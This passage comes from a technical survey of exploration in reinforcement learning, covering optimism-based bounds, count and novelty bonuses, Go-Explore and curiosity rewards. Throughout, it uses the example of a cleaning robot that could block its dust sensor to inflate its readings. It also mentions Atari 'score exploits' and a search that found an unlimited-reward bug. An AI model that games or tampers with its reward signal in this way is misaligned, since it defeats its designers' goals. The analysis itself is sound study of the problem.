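This bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on δ, and assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by four, whereas adding just one step to the combination lock multiplies the time that random action needs by four. The bound is much more sensitive to the discount factor, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million. The bound limits how many poor steps the agent takes but not when it takes them, so an agent might behave well for a long time and then start exploring. Regret bounds for MDPs, which came a little later, also account for how much reward each poor step loses.

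The proof requires that:

- there are finitely many states and actions;
- the agent can always tell which state it is in;
- the next state depends only on the present state and action, with probabilities that don't change;
- the designer knows an upper limit on the reward.

Brafman and Tennenholtz believed that the last condition was unnecessary, since the agent could raise its estimate of Rmax whenever a reward matched or exceeded it. But they hadn't proved this, and they warned that the agent might explore too little if its estimate was too low.

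The numbers in these proofs are too large to use directly. Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula for m includes the term (4NTRmax/ε)³. With ten states, T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, that term comes to 64 billion trials of every state-action pair. They admitted they had little idea how well R-max would do in practice, and pointed out that the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. A bound polynomial in the number of states is then not much help. Kearns and Singh were similarly cautious about E3, whose original bound grows with about the fifth power of the number of states.

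Designers can choose a much smaller m than the proofs require. Szita and Lőrincz compared several algorithms on RiverSwim, a small test problem whose six states represent positions in a river. E3 and R-max earned almost equal total rewards of about 3.02 and 3.01 million. Szita and Lőrincz's own optimistic algorithm reached 3.20 million, about 6% more than R-max. It updates its model after every trial, whereas R-max does not use its data on a state-action pair until the pair has had m trials.

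Strehl and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are MDPs in which the sample complexity is at least proportional to the number of state-action pairs. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) later gave upper and lower bounds on sample complexity that match up to logarithmic factors.

### Traps

A trap is a state or group of states that the agent can't leave and where it can earn little. If the flat had a staircase, the robot could fall down it and be stuck on a landing with little to clean. R-max does nothing to prevent this. Until the robot has tried driving over the edge, R-max assigns that action a value of Rmax/(1 − γ), the same as every other unknown state-action pair, so the robot has as much reason to try it as to try the kitchen.

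The guarantees still hold after the fall because sample complexity compares the agent's policy with the best policy from its current state. For a robot at the bottom of the stairs, the best available policy is to sweep the landing, so the fall doesn't count as a continuing failure. Kearns and Singh adopt a similar standard for discounted rewards, since an agent can't make up later for what they call its "youthful mistakes". For undiscounted rewards, they first assume that a policy's long-run average reward doesn't depend on where the agent starts. They then extend the result to other MDPs by comparing the agent's reward with what a policy earns from its worst starting state.

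Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this standard with an example. Suppose only one action in the first state is safe and the others lead somewhere much worse. A learner without prior knowledge can't know which action is safe until it has tried the others, and by then it may be too late. They conclude that their results matter mainly when the agent can reach any state from any other. Later proofs about general environments, where this often isn't possible, make the problem of traps more precise.

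### Pairs that R-max never tries

R-max is optimistic about every unknown pair, but it doesn't necessarily try them all. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen, where sweeping is a known action worth 30 if repeated for ever. With Rmax at 6, an untried action is worth 60 in the state where the robot can take it, and each move needed to get there reduces that value by 10%. If the robot has to make seven moves that earn nothing, the untried action is worth only 60 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 28.7 from the kitchen, so the robot stays and, if nothing else changes, will never make the trip. With six moves the value is 31.9, and the robot goes.

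The designer's choice of Rmax therefore affects whether the robot discovers that it can block its sensor. A designer thinking only of dust would set Rmax at 6, and the robot would travel at most six idle moves from the kitchen to test an unknown action by the curtain. A blocked sensor registers 50 grams per step. If the designer set Rmax at 50 to cover anything the sensor could register, the robot would travel up to 26 idle moves. With either setting, the robot will plan to return once it has blocked the beam m times.

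Designers who know enough about the task can also set a separate upper limit for each pair. The refined bound of Strehl and colleagues then depends only on the number of pairs whose limit is at least V* − ε, where V* is the value of the best policy from that state. R-max can ignore the others without losing more than ε. This guarantee requires each limit to be at least as high as the pair's true value, measured by the reward the agent observes. A designer who gave the curtain a low limit because there is no dust behind it would lose the guarantee, since blocking the beam really does produce a high reading. But the robot would leave the curtain alone as long as it knew of something that looked better.

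## Bonuses that shrink with each visit, 2005–2026

R-max gives a state-action pair the highest possible value until the agent has tried it m times, even if it has never produced any reward. Rao and Whiteson, who developed a related algorithm called V-MAX, attribute R-max's poor practical results to this early period, when exploration within each state is effectively random.

The alternative is to use every trial immediately and reduce the agent's optimism a little each time. Strehl and Littman, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, gave the first proof in 2005 that such a method is efficient. Their 2008 article added a simpler version, MBIE-EB (the EB stands for "exploration bonus"), which computes its values from

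Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′) max Q(s′, b) + β/√n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and the other symbols mean the same as for R-max. The bonus is β after one trial, β/2 after four and β/10 after a hundred. A state-action pair that the agent has never tried gets the highest possible value.

Strehl and Littman choose β so that the estimates almost never fall below the true values. With rewards between 0 and 1, each trial of a pair gives a sample of its value, namely the reward plus γ times the best value attainable from the next state. This sample lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n samples is too low by β/√n or more with probability at most e^(−2β²(1−γ)²). Setting this equal to δ/(2SAm), which allows for m possible counts of each of the SA pairs, gives

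β = √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2) / (1 − γ)

The agent uses its own estimate of the best value attainable from the next state, because the true value is unknown. All the estimates start at the maximum, and the bonus covers the sampling error at each round of planning, so the estimates stay optimistic with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

This β is very conservative. For RiverSwim, the six-state river problem, with γ = 0.95, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it is about 50 times the largest reward, while the best setting Strehl and Littman found by experiment was 0.4 times that reward.

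### How planning carries the bonus back

As in Dyna-Q+, the bonus also raises the values of actions that lead to the little-known state-action pair. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to ordinary planning in an MDP whose rewards include the bonuses.

For example, suppose β is 20 grams and the cleaning robot has swept the kitchen 10,000 times. The bonus for sweeping there is 0.2, so sweeping for ever is worth (3 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.9) = 32. Three moves away, the robot can nudge a curtain, which it has done four times without earning anything or changing its position. The bonus for nudging is therefore 10. If the robot has made each of the three moves 400 times, their bonuses are 1 each. In the model, nudging the curtain for ever is worth 100, and going there to do it is worth

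1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 100 ≈ 76

The robot therefore sets off for the curtain.

The bonus for nudging the curtain shrinks with each nudge, and after about 60 nudges in total, returning to the kitchen is worth more than another nudge. But if nudging the curtain blocked the light sensor, the high readings would keep the robot there, as they would with UCB1 or R-max.

Strehl and Littman tested their methods on RiverSwim and on SixArms, where six actions lead, with different probabilities, to rooms with different rewards. On SixArms, their two methods quickly ruled out the poor actions, whereas R-max and E3 settled on an inferior policy if m was low and wasted many trials on clearly bad actions if m was high. The difference on RiverSwim was smaller. In the comparison by Szita and Lőrincz, MBIE-EB earned about 3% more than R-max, and the original version of MBIE about 5% more.

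The proofs don't show this advantage. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sample complexity bound for MBIE-EB is the same as for R-max.

### UCRL2: planning in the most favourable plausible MDP

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, bound the regret of an algorithm called UCRL2, which works in phases:

1. The agent estimates every average reward and transition probability from its data.
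2. It forms the set of plausible MDPs, meaning those whose rewards and probabilities are close enough to the estimates. The allowed distance shrinks as the agent tries a pair more often.
3. It finds the plausible MDP that offers the highest long-run average reward, together with a nearly optimal policy for it.
4. It follows this policy until it has tried some pair as often during the phase as in all earlier phases together, and then plans again.

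Although there are infinitely many plausible MDPs, the agent can carry out the third step by finding the most favourable probabilities directly. Suppose crossing to the kitchen has worked 8 times out of 10, and the probabilities may differ from these frequencies by a total of 0.3. The agent moves half of that, 0.15 of probability, from the worst outcome to the best, and plans as if crossing worked 95% of the time. The best outcome can be any state, even one that the action has never led to, so UCRL2 can be optimistic about where an action leads as well as about its reward.

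The regret bound depends on the diameter D, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. The two-room flat has a diameter of about 1.1, because crossing occasionally fails. The ten-step combination lock has a diameter of 9. An MDP with an inescapable trap has an infinite diameter, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

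Over T steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 D S √(A T ln(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the main growth is with √T, regret per step falls towards zero. Jaksch and colleagues calculate that the earlier guarantees for E3 and R-max translate at best into regret that grows with T^(2/3). Over a million steps, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, before the other factors.

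They also prove that for any algorithm there are MDPs in which the expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCRL2's bound is √(DS) times this lower bound. Its constant also matters in small problems. For the two-room flat with δ = 0.1, UCRL2's bound exceeds T, the most regret possible, for roughly the first 163,000 steps.

*Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduced the regret bound to about √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. This is close to the lower bound when Γ is small.

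### UCBVI: a bonus on the value

Random errors in the estimated transition probabilities partly cancel when the agent averages the values of the next states. UCRL2 doesn't take advantage of this. For every state-action pair, it allows for errors in S separate transition probabilities as if they all pushed the value upwards. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) uses the cancellation in an algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration).

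Azar and colleagues study tasks divided into episodes of H steps, without discounting. After K episodes, T = KH. The agent plans backwards from the last step of the episode, using its estimated model and, in the simpler version, the bonus

7 H ln(5SAT/δ) / √n(s, a)

The factor H is there because the total reward in an episode is at most H. For large T, the regret is at most about H√(SAT), compared with HS√(AT) for UCRL2 in the same setting. With 100 states, the new bound is 10 times smaller.

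A second version also looks at how much the value varies among the next states. If an action leads to one of two equally good rooms, the agent doesn't need to know which is more likely, so a small bonus is enough. The variances at individual steps could each be as large as H², which would allow a total of H³ over an episode. But their sum is related to the variance of the whole episode's return, which is at most about H². This saves a factor of √H and reduces the bound to about

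√(HSAT)

which matches the lower limit for this setting apart from logarithms. The improvement required at least H³S³A steps. With H = 20, S = 100 and A = 4, that is 32 billion steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, later proved an optimal bound for a related algorithm without this long initial period. Work on the original algorithm continued with *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025).

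### Q-learning with the same kind of bonus

UCRL2 and UCBVI store a model of the environment, which can require S²AH transition estimates if the probabilities differ from step to step. Q-learning needs only SAH values, which with the same numbers means 8,000 entries instead of 800,000. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) showed that Q-learning can also explore efficiently if it uses bonuses.

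Every entry starts at H, the highest possible return. On the t-th visit to a pair at a given step of the episode, the agent updates its entry by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + V(s′) + b ]

where V(s′) is the highest entry for the next state, capped at H, and the bonus b is proportional to √(H³/t), apart from a logarithmic factor. Without a model, the bonus travels back through the table one step at a time as the agent revisits states.

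The step size also has to change. A step size of 1/t would give every past update equal weight, including early ones based on poor estimates of the next state's value. Jin and colleagues use α = (H + 1)/(H + t), which favours recent updates. With H = 10, the update on the tenth visit has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.1. Earlier results required a number of samples exponential in H.

The table below gives the bounds that Jin and colleagues compare, without constants or logarithms. Their analysis allows the transition probabilities to differ at each step of the episode, which adds a factor of √H to the bound for UCBVI. The last column shows each bound divided by the lower limit for H = 20 and S = 100.

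| Method | Regret for large T | Multiple of the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | at least H²S√(AT) | 200 |
| UCBVI, with variance-based bonus | H√(SAT) | 1 |
| Q-learning, simple bonus | H²√(SAT) | 20 |
| Q-learning, variance-based bonus | H^1.5 √(SAT) | 4.5 |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | H√(SAT) | 1 |

Jin and colleagues give a worst-case lower bound on regret for epsilon-greedy Q-learning with entries that start at zero. The bound is proportional to the smaller of A^(H/2) and the total number of steps, T. With four actions (A) and 20 steps per episode (H), A^(H/2) is about a million, so regret can grow in proportion to T for about a million steps. Adding two steps to the episode multiplies that period by four.

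### When random exploration is enough

This lower limit applies to the hardest environments, and epsilon-greedy agents often do well in others. Jin and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a simulator lets the agent test any state-action pair directly. The most efficient algorithms can then simply choose pairs uniformly at random. The advantage of directed exploration therefore comes from reaching distant pairs.

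Liu and Brunskill looked for environments in which a random walk reaches everything reasonably soon. They analysed Q-learning with purely random actions using the covering length, the time an agent needs to have a good chance of trying every state-action pair at least once. If the covering length is polynomial in the size of the environment, so is the time needed to learn. They showed that the covering length is polynomial when the walk spreads quickly through the environment and doesn't visit any state too rarely in the long run.

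An agent may not need to visit everything, however. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) proved bounds that depend on the myopic exploration gap. This gap is large if, whenever the agent's current policy is poor, its random moves already take it fairly often to the states that some considerably better policy typically visits. The agent can then improve in stages, without having to find the best policy by chance. The number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it needs about four times as much data when the gap is half as large.

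Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested a similar idea against standard benchmarks. They consider a simple learner for deterministic environments. To choose its first action, the learner tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one at random until the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average return and repeats the process for the next action. The effective horizon is

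h = k + log m / log A

for the k and m that let this learner find the best policy most cheaply with a probability of at least one half. The total cost is H²A^h steps. With H = 20 and A = 4, an effective horizon of 3 requires 25,600 steps, whereas an effective horizon of 10 requires about 420 million. A long task can have a short effective horizon if good early actions also improve the average result of random play afterwards.

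Laidlaw and colleagues computed this measure exactly for 155 deterministic MDPs from common benchmarks, including Atari games. They compared it with the results of DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network and epsilon-greedy exploration, and PPO, which samples actions from a policy that it adjusts directly. Earlier theoretical bounds were poor predictors of when these algorithms would succeed. Bounds based on the effective horizon did better on all four metrics. The algorithms tended to succeed when the action with the best average result when followed by random play was also the best action overall. A follow-up paper extended the approach to environments with random transitions.

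These results help explain why random exploration remains common even though its worst-case guarantees are poor. Benchmarks may also be easier to explore than other environments, because researchers choose many of them to be learnable. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) still presents optimism as a main technique for limiting regret. But it also describes how entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random, encourages exploration and makes the agent less likely to settle on an inferior deterministic policy.

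### How many unrewarded steps must go right

The length of a task matters less than how many steps in a row the agent has to get right before it sees any benefit, and what happens when it makes a mistake. Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, picks between two actions at random, and has to get 20 places forward. It needs 420 moves on average if a wrong move takes it back one place (or leaves it where it is at the closed end), but about 2.1 million if a wrong move takes it back to the start.

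Intermediate rewards make a similar difference. Suppose the cleaning robot has five actions, ε is 0.1, and drawing the curtain across its sensor takes four moves. If the reading stays at zero until the last move and none of the four looks best beforehand, the robot needs about six million attempts. But if each move covers a little more of the sensor and raises the reading, the robot can learn the moves one at a time. The first takes about 50 attempts, and all four take about 230 if a single success is enough to make a move look best.

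R-max with m = 1 would need at most 17 attempts in either case, if the moves were reliable, nothing else in the flat was untried and Rmax was high enough to make the search worthwhile. Directed exploration would therefore help the robot discover the first kind of interference very much sooner, but would speed up discovery of the second kind much less.

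## Counting visits in large environments, 2016–2026

The bonuses described so far depend on how often the agent has tried an action in a state. Counting is easy when the cleaning robot's state is just the room it is in. But the state might instead be the latest image from the robot's camera. If the light changes or the robot moves a centimetre, the image is new, so almost every count is zero and almost every state has the same bonus. The robot can then no longer use the bonuses to decide where to go.

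Researchers mostly studied this problem using Atari 2600 games, in which the agent learns from the screen image. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) shrank each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still allows 8¹⁷⁶⁴ different images, a number with about 1,600 digits. They noted that visit counts had played no part in the field's recent successes and most practical agents still relied on simple rules such as epsilon-greedy.

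### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible image based on the images seen so far. Their model estimates the probability of each pixel's shade from neighbouring pixels above and to the left, then multiplies these probabilities. An image made of familiar parts can therefore have a fairly high probability even if that exact image has never appeared.

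Let ρ be the probability of an image just before the agent observes it, and ρ′ the probability of the same image just after the model has learned from that one observation. If the model simply kept counts, and the image had appeared N times among n, then ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues apply the same two equations to any density model, treating the count N̂ and the total n̂ as unknowns:

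ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second gives ρ′(N̂/ρ + 1) = N̂ + 1, and solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For an image that has appeared 3 times in 100, a model that keeps exact counts has ρ = 0.03 and ρ′ = 4/101 ≈ 0.0396, and the formula returns 3.

Now suppose the robot photographs the kitchen from a slightly new angle, and the probability of the image rises from 0.002 to 0.0025. The pseudo-count is about 4, although the robot has never recorded that exact image. Behind the curtain, the probability of an unfamiliar image rises from 0.000005 to 0.000505, a hundredfold increase, and the pseudo-count is about 0.01. The bonus is

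β / √(N̂ + 0.01)

With β at 0.05, the value Bellemare and colleagues used, the exploration bonus is 0.025 for the kitchen and 0.35 for the view behind the curtain.

They tested the estimate on Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the true count. But pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the fraction differed between the far side and the starting point. Pseudo-counts are therefore better for ranking states by familiarity than for estimating how often the agent has visited each one.

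The density model also has to learn at a suitable rate. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which used a neural network called PixelCNN as the density model, notes that the theory requires this rate to fall over time. If each observation always moved the model by the same proportion, the pseudo-count would level off instead of growing with further visits.

The old guarantees still hold when the model keeps exact counts. Bellemare and colleagues were confident that someone could prove similar results for larger environments, but they didn't prove any.

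### Hashing and random networks

In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) group similar states and count visits to each group. They compute k weighted sums of an image's pixel values, each with its own fixed random weights, and keep only the sign of each sum. The k signs form a hash code, which similar images tend to share. The agent receives a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times the current image's code has occurred.

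With k at 16, there are 65,536 possible codes. If k is too small, very different scenes share a code and the agent has no reason to visit the new ones. If k is too large, almost every image has its own code and the original problem returns. Similar pixels don't always mean similar situations, so Tang and colleagues also trained a network to compress the images and hashed the compressed versions.

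TRPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, never reached the goal on any of four simulated control tasks with rare rewards. With the hashing bonus added, it reached the goal on all four. On the Atari game Frostbite, the best version with hashing scored 5,214, compared with 2,869 for TRPO alone.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measures novelty without estimating a count. It uses a neural network with random weights that never change. A second network learns to predict the first network's output for each image the agent observes, and the bonus is the squared prediction error. For example, if the fixed network's output for an image is (0.3, −1.2) and the prediction is (0.1, −0.9), the bonus is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. After many similar images, the prediction might be (0.29, −1.19), and the bonus falls to 0.0002.

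The fixed network's outputs are arbitrary, but they are useful because a network usually predicts better on images like those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits by training the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as it trained on more examples of it. Because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, random network distillation (RND) avoids one cause of some curious agents' attraction to noise.

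### Bonuses that arrive after the visit

R-max is optimistic about actions the agent has not tried, but pseudo-counts, hashing and RND give a bonus only once the agent has reached a new state. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent therefore still needs undirected exploration to find new states.

The bonuses also depend on the state rather than the action. Tang and colleagues tried counting state-action pairs instead and found no significant improvement, possibly because their policy was already random enough to try most actions in a new state.

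A bonus might therefore reward the cleaning robot for finding the curtain but not for discovering that the curtain can block the light sensor. Blocking the sensor earns little or no bonus if it barely changes the camera image. The robot would then have to block the sensor by chance, though it might do so sooner because the bonus had brought it to the curtain more often.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge is difficult

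The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the best-known test of these methods. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, avoid a creature, pick up a key and go back to one of two doors. Most of these actions earn no reward, and Burda and colleagues note that even a perfect player may go hundreds of steps between rewards. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) adds that finishing the level requires visiting at least 15 rooms, collecting three of the four keys and saving two of them until near the end.

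Epsilon-greedy exploration fails here for much the same reason that random action fails on the combination lock. Until the agent finds a reward, its greedy moves have nothing to guide them, and one mistake can lose the agent a life. Burda and colleagues report that a purely random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

Extensive training can overcome part of the difficulty. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents without exploration bonuses had scored up to 2,500 points but had not finished the first level, even after as many as 22 billion frames of play.

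In the original experiments, Bellemare and colleagues' DQN agent reached 15 rooms within 50 million frames with pseudo-count bonuses, and only two without them. The table gives average scores from the early studies. An average human player scores 4,753.

| Learner and bonus | Study | Frames | Score with bonus | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, pseudo-counts | Bellemare and colleagues | 100 million | 3,439 | close to 0 |
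| A3C, pseudo-counts | Bellemare and colleagues | 200 million | 143 | 0.06 |
| TRPO, best hashing method | Tang and colleagues | 200 million | 238 | 0 |
| PPO, RND | Burda and colleagues | 1.97 billion | 8,152 | 2,497 |

The bonuses are hard to rank from these scores because the learning algorithms and amounts of training differ so much. The RND agent trained on about 20 times as many frames as the DQN agent with pseudo-counts. With that much training, PPO without any bonus scored about the same as the DQN agent with pseudo-counts did after 50 million frames (2,461). Pseudo-counts did far worse with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value function separately, than with DQN. The score of A3C with pseudo-counts rose from 143 to 1,127 when Bellemare and colleagues stopped treating each lost life as the end of an episode.

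In another experiment, Burda and colleagues trained agents on the RND bonus alone, without the game's reward. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a top score of 6,700 points. Keys open doors to unfamiliar rooms, so the agents collected points as a side effect of looking for novelty. They stopped collecting the same points once this became repetitive, whereas an agent that also receives the game's reward has a reason to continue.

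RND rarely got the agent through the whole first level. To finish it, the agent has to leave two easy doors closed, giving up the immediate reward for opening them, so that it has enough keys for the final room. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus could handle local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that depend on each other over a long period. They also noticed that once agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They thought this might be because such situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

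### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues argued that bonuses have two basic weaknesses, the first of which they called detachment. Suppose an agent explores half of one maze, wanders into another and explores all of it. The bonuses on the path through the first maze are already used up, so nothing leads the agent back to the part it hasn't explored, and its network may have forgotten the way.

The other weakness, derailment, occurs when random moves stop the agent from returning to a promising state. If the route takes 200 precise actions and ε is 0.1, the chance of completing it without a random action is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. With ε at 0.01, the chance is about 13%. Not every random action would ruin the attempt, but the problem gets worse as the route gets longer.

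Go-Explore keeps an archive of states and the routes to them. It groups similar states into cells, for example by shrinking the screen to 11 by 8 pixels with only a few shades of grey. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those that look promising, such as cells it has rarely visited.
2. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
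3. It explores from there with random actions.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones.

In the third step, the agent acts randomly for up to 100 steps in Atari games, repeating its previous action with probability 0.95 so that it keeps moving in one direction. The archive therefore directs where exploration starts, but not which actions the agent tries from there.

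Finally, a neural network learns from the best routes, with random disturbances added so that it can't just memorise a sequence of actions. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) report an average of 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, up from a previous best of 11,618. When they defined the cells using knowledge of the game, such as the room number and the keys held, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

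They also compared Go-Explore with a count-based bonus on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. The bonus agent found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as much training as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. Both methods grouped states into the same cells, so poor grouping can't explain the difference, and the result is good evidence that returning before exploring helps.

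Designers can restore a simulator to an earlier state, but not a physical robot. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore also trained a policy to return to the chosen cell. With cells based on knowledge of the game, the policy averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When they explored with the policy instead of random actions, they eventually found more than four times as many new cells.

### Changing only the bonus

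In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the progress came from the bonuses. Every agent used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and trained for 200 million frames. The games sometimes repeated the previous action at random to prevent memorisation. They compared pseudo-counts, RND and a curiosity bonus with epsilon-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept the same settings for the other games.

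On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points and often scored more. But the newer bonuses did no better than the pseudo-counts from 2016, which reached about 5,000 points with Rainbow. On the other five hard games, Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between the bonuses and epsilon-greedy, except on Gravitar, where epsilon-greedy was clearly better. Researchers had classed these games as hard because DQN with epsilon-greedy did badly on them, but epsilon-greedy was competitive when paired with a better learning algorithm.

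The bonuses generally gave no advantage on easier games and sometimes hurt performance. Pseudo-counts did worse than epsilon-greedy on every game in the second test set except Seaquest, while RND and the curiosity bonus only matched epsilon-greedy. An agent with a bonus learns to maximise the game's reward plus the bonus, which can lead it away from the best way to play. NoisyNets doesn't change the reward, and it gave the most consistent results overall.

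In easy games, an agent can also find an unintended strategy through random exploration, without a bonus, if the strategy is easy to reach. Bellemare and colleagues list eight games in which epsilon-greedy exploration finds a "score exploit", which maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. These are cases of reward gaming rather than interference.

Taïga and colleagues' design separates the effect of the bonus from the effects of a better network or more training. Their follow-up, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga et al., 2020), suggests that architectural changes may explain the recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge better than improved exploration does. The earlier table fits this, since scores varied widely with the learner even when the type of bonus stayed the same.

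However, the comparison doesn't show how well each bonus works under its best conditions. Taïga and colleagues left out other techniques from the RND paper that had been critical to its final score, though they thought these might help other bonuses too. The original RND agents also trained for about ten times as long. Because the settings came from one game, some of the losses on easy games may reflect a badly chosen bonus weight rather than a problem with bonuses in general.

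Later researchers working on bonuses largely accepted the criticism and tried to fix the problem. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) cites the study as showing that popular bonuses do worse than NoisyNets. Its method trains several value functions and bases the bonus on the uncertainty they indicate, following the idea behind upper confidence bounds. Across 49 Atari games, it had higher mean and median scores than the other bonus methods that used the same kind of update.

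*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) also acknowledges that bonuses distract agents on easy tasks. Its method, EIPO, automatically lowers the weight of the bonus when the task reward is enough and raises it when the agent needs to explore. The paper reports consistent gains across 61 Atari games, which supports the view that a fixed weight caused much of the distraction.

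### Bonus methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing new bonuses and often compare them with RND. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to correct inconsistencies in the RND bonus by training the predictor on random samples around the target network's output instead of the output itself. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the bonus to the agent's value estimates rather than its reward, and compares this method with RND on four classic exploration problems and six Atari games.

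Montezuma's Revenge is still difficult for bonus methods with modest training budgets. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes it as a game where most such methods fail to score. The paper's bonus, which rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, achieved a non-trivial score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Never Give Up scored nothing in 50 million steps, but the researchers had to write their own version because there was no official code.

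Other recent work relies less on bonuses and more on keeping track of promising states. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) explores with a tree search guided by uncertainty and treats policy training as a separate problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the search also found a bug that gives unlimited reward. *TopoExplore* (2026) builds on the archive idea and uses the same Atari settings as Go-Explore to make the two comparable. Its baselines include PPO with RND and PPO with a curiosity bonus.

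## Curiosity rewards and the noisy-TV problem, 1991–2026

Pseudo-counts and random network distillation reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. With curiosity rewards, the agent instead trains a world model to predict the next state from the current state and an action. It earns an intrinsic reward when the prediction is wrong or when the model improves.

The state can include more than the camera image. If the cleaning robot's model also predicts the dust reading, the robot earns a large curiosity reward the first time the curtain blocks the light beam.

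### Prediction error and improvement in prediction

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, made the intrinsic reward proportional to the world model's error:

reward = distance between the predicted next state and the actual one

The agent seeks out situations that its model predicts badly, the model trains on the data the agent collects there, and the curiosity reward fades as the predictions improve. The learning algorithm needs no changes because it handles this reward like any other.

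Suppose a switch in the flat always turns on a lamp. The world model predicts a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the lamp comes on. The prediction starts at 0.5 and moves 10% of the way towards the outcome after each press. The robot earns 0.5 for the first press, 0.45 for the second and less than 0.003 for the fifty-first. It can never earn more than 5 in total, however often it presses the switch.

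Next to the switch is a display that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability each time the robot looks at it. If the model predicts p, its error is p half the time and 1 − p the other half, which averages 0.5 whatever p is. The robot therefore earns an average of 0.5 per look, even after a million looks. After about ten looks, it has earned as much as it could ever get from the lamp.

Schmidhuber's second proposal, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), was to reward improvement. The agent tries to bring about situations in which it has learned to expect to learn something. In its simplest form, the reward is

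reward = error before a training step − error after it

Schmidhuber built such a system from four networks and used Q-learning to choose the actions. In an artificial environment with random transitions, it could do better than earlier systems that trained their world models by ad hoc methods such as random search.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, point out that this one-step version measures both errors on the same observation, which makes it a noisy guide to what the model can learn. If the coin-flip display shows 1, for example, the prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.55, and the error on that same 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The robot earns 0.05 although it has learned nothing about the next flip. As long as the model keeps moving 10% of the way towards each observation, the robot earns an average of 0.05 per look, which is more than the lamp gives it from the second press onwards.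 The reward for looking fades only if the model's steps shrink as data accumulate, or if the agent measures the improvement on a fresh observation.
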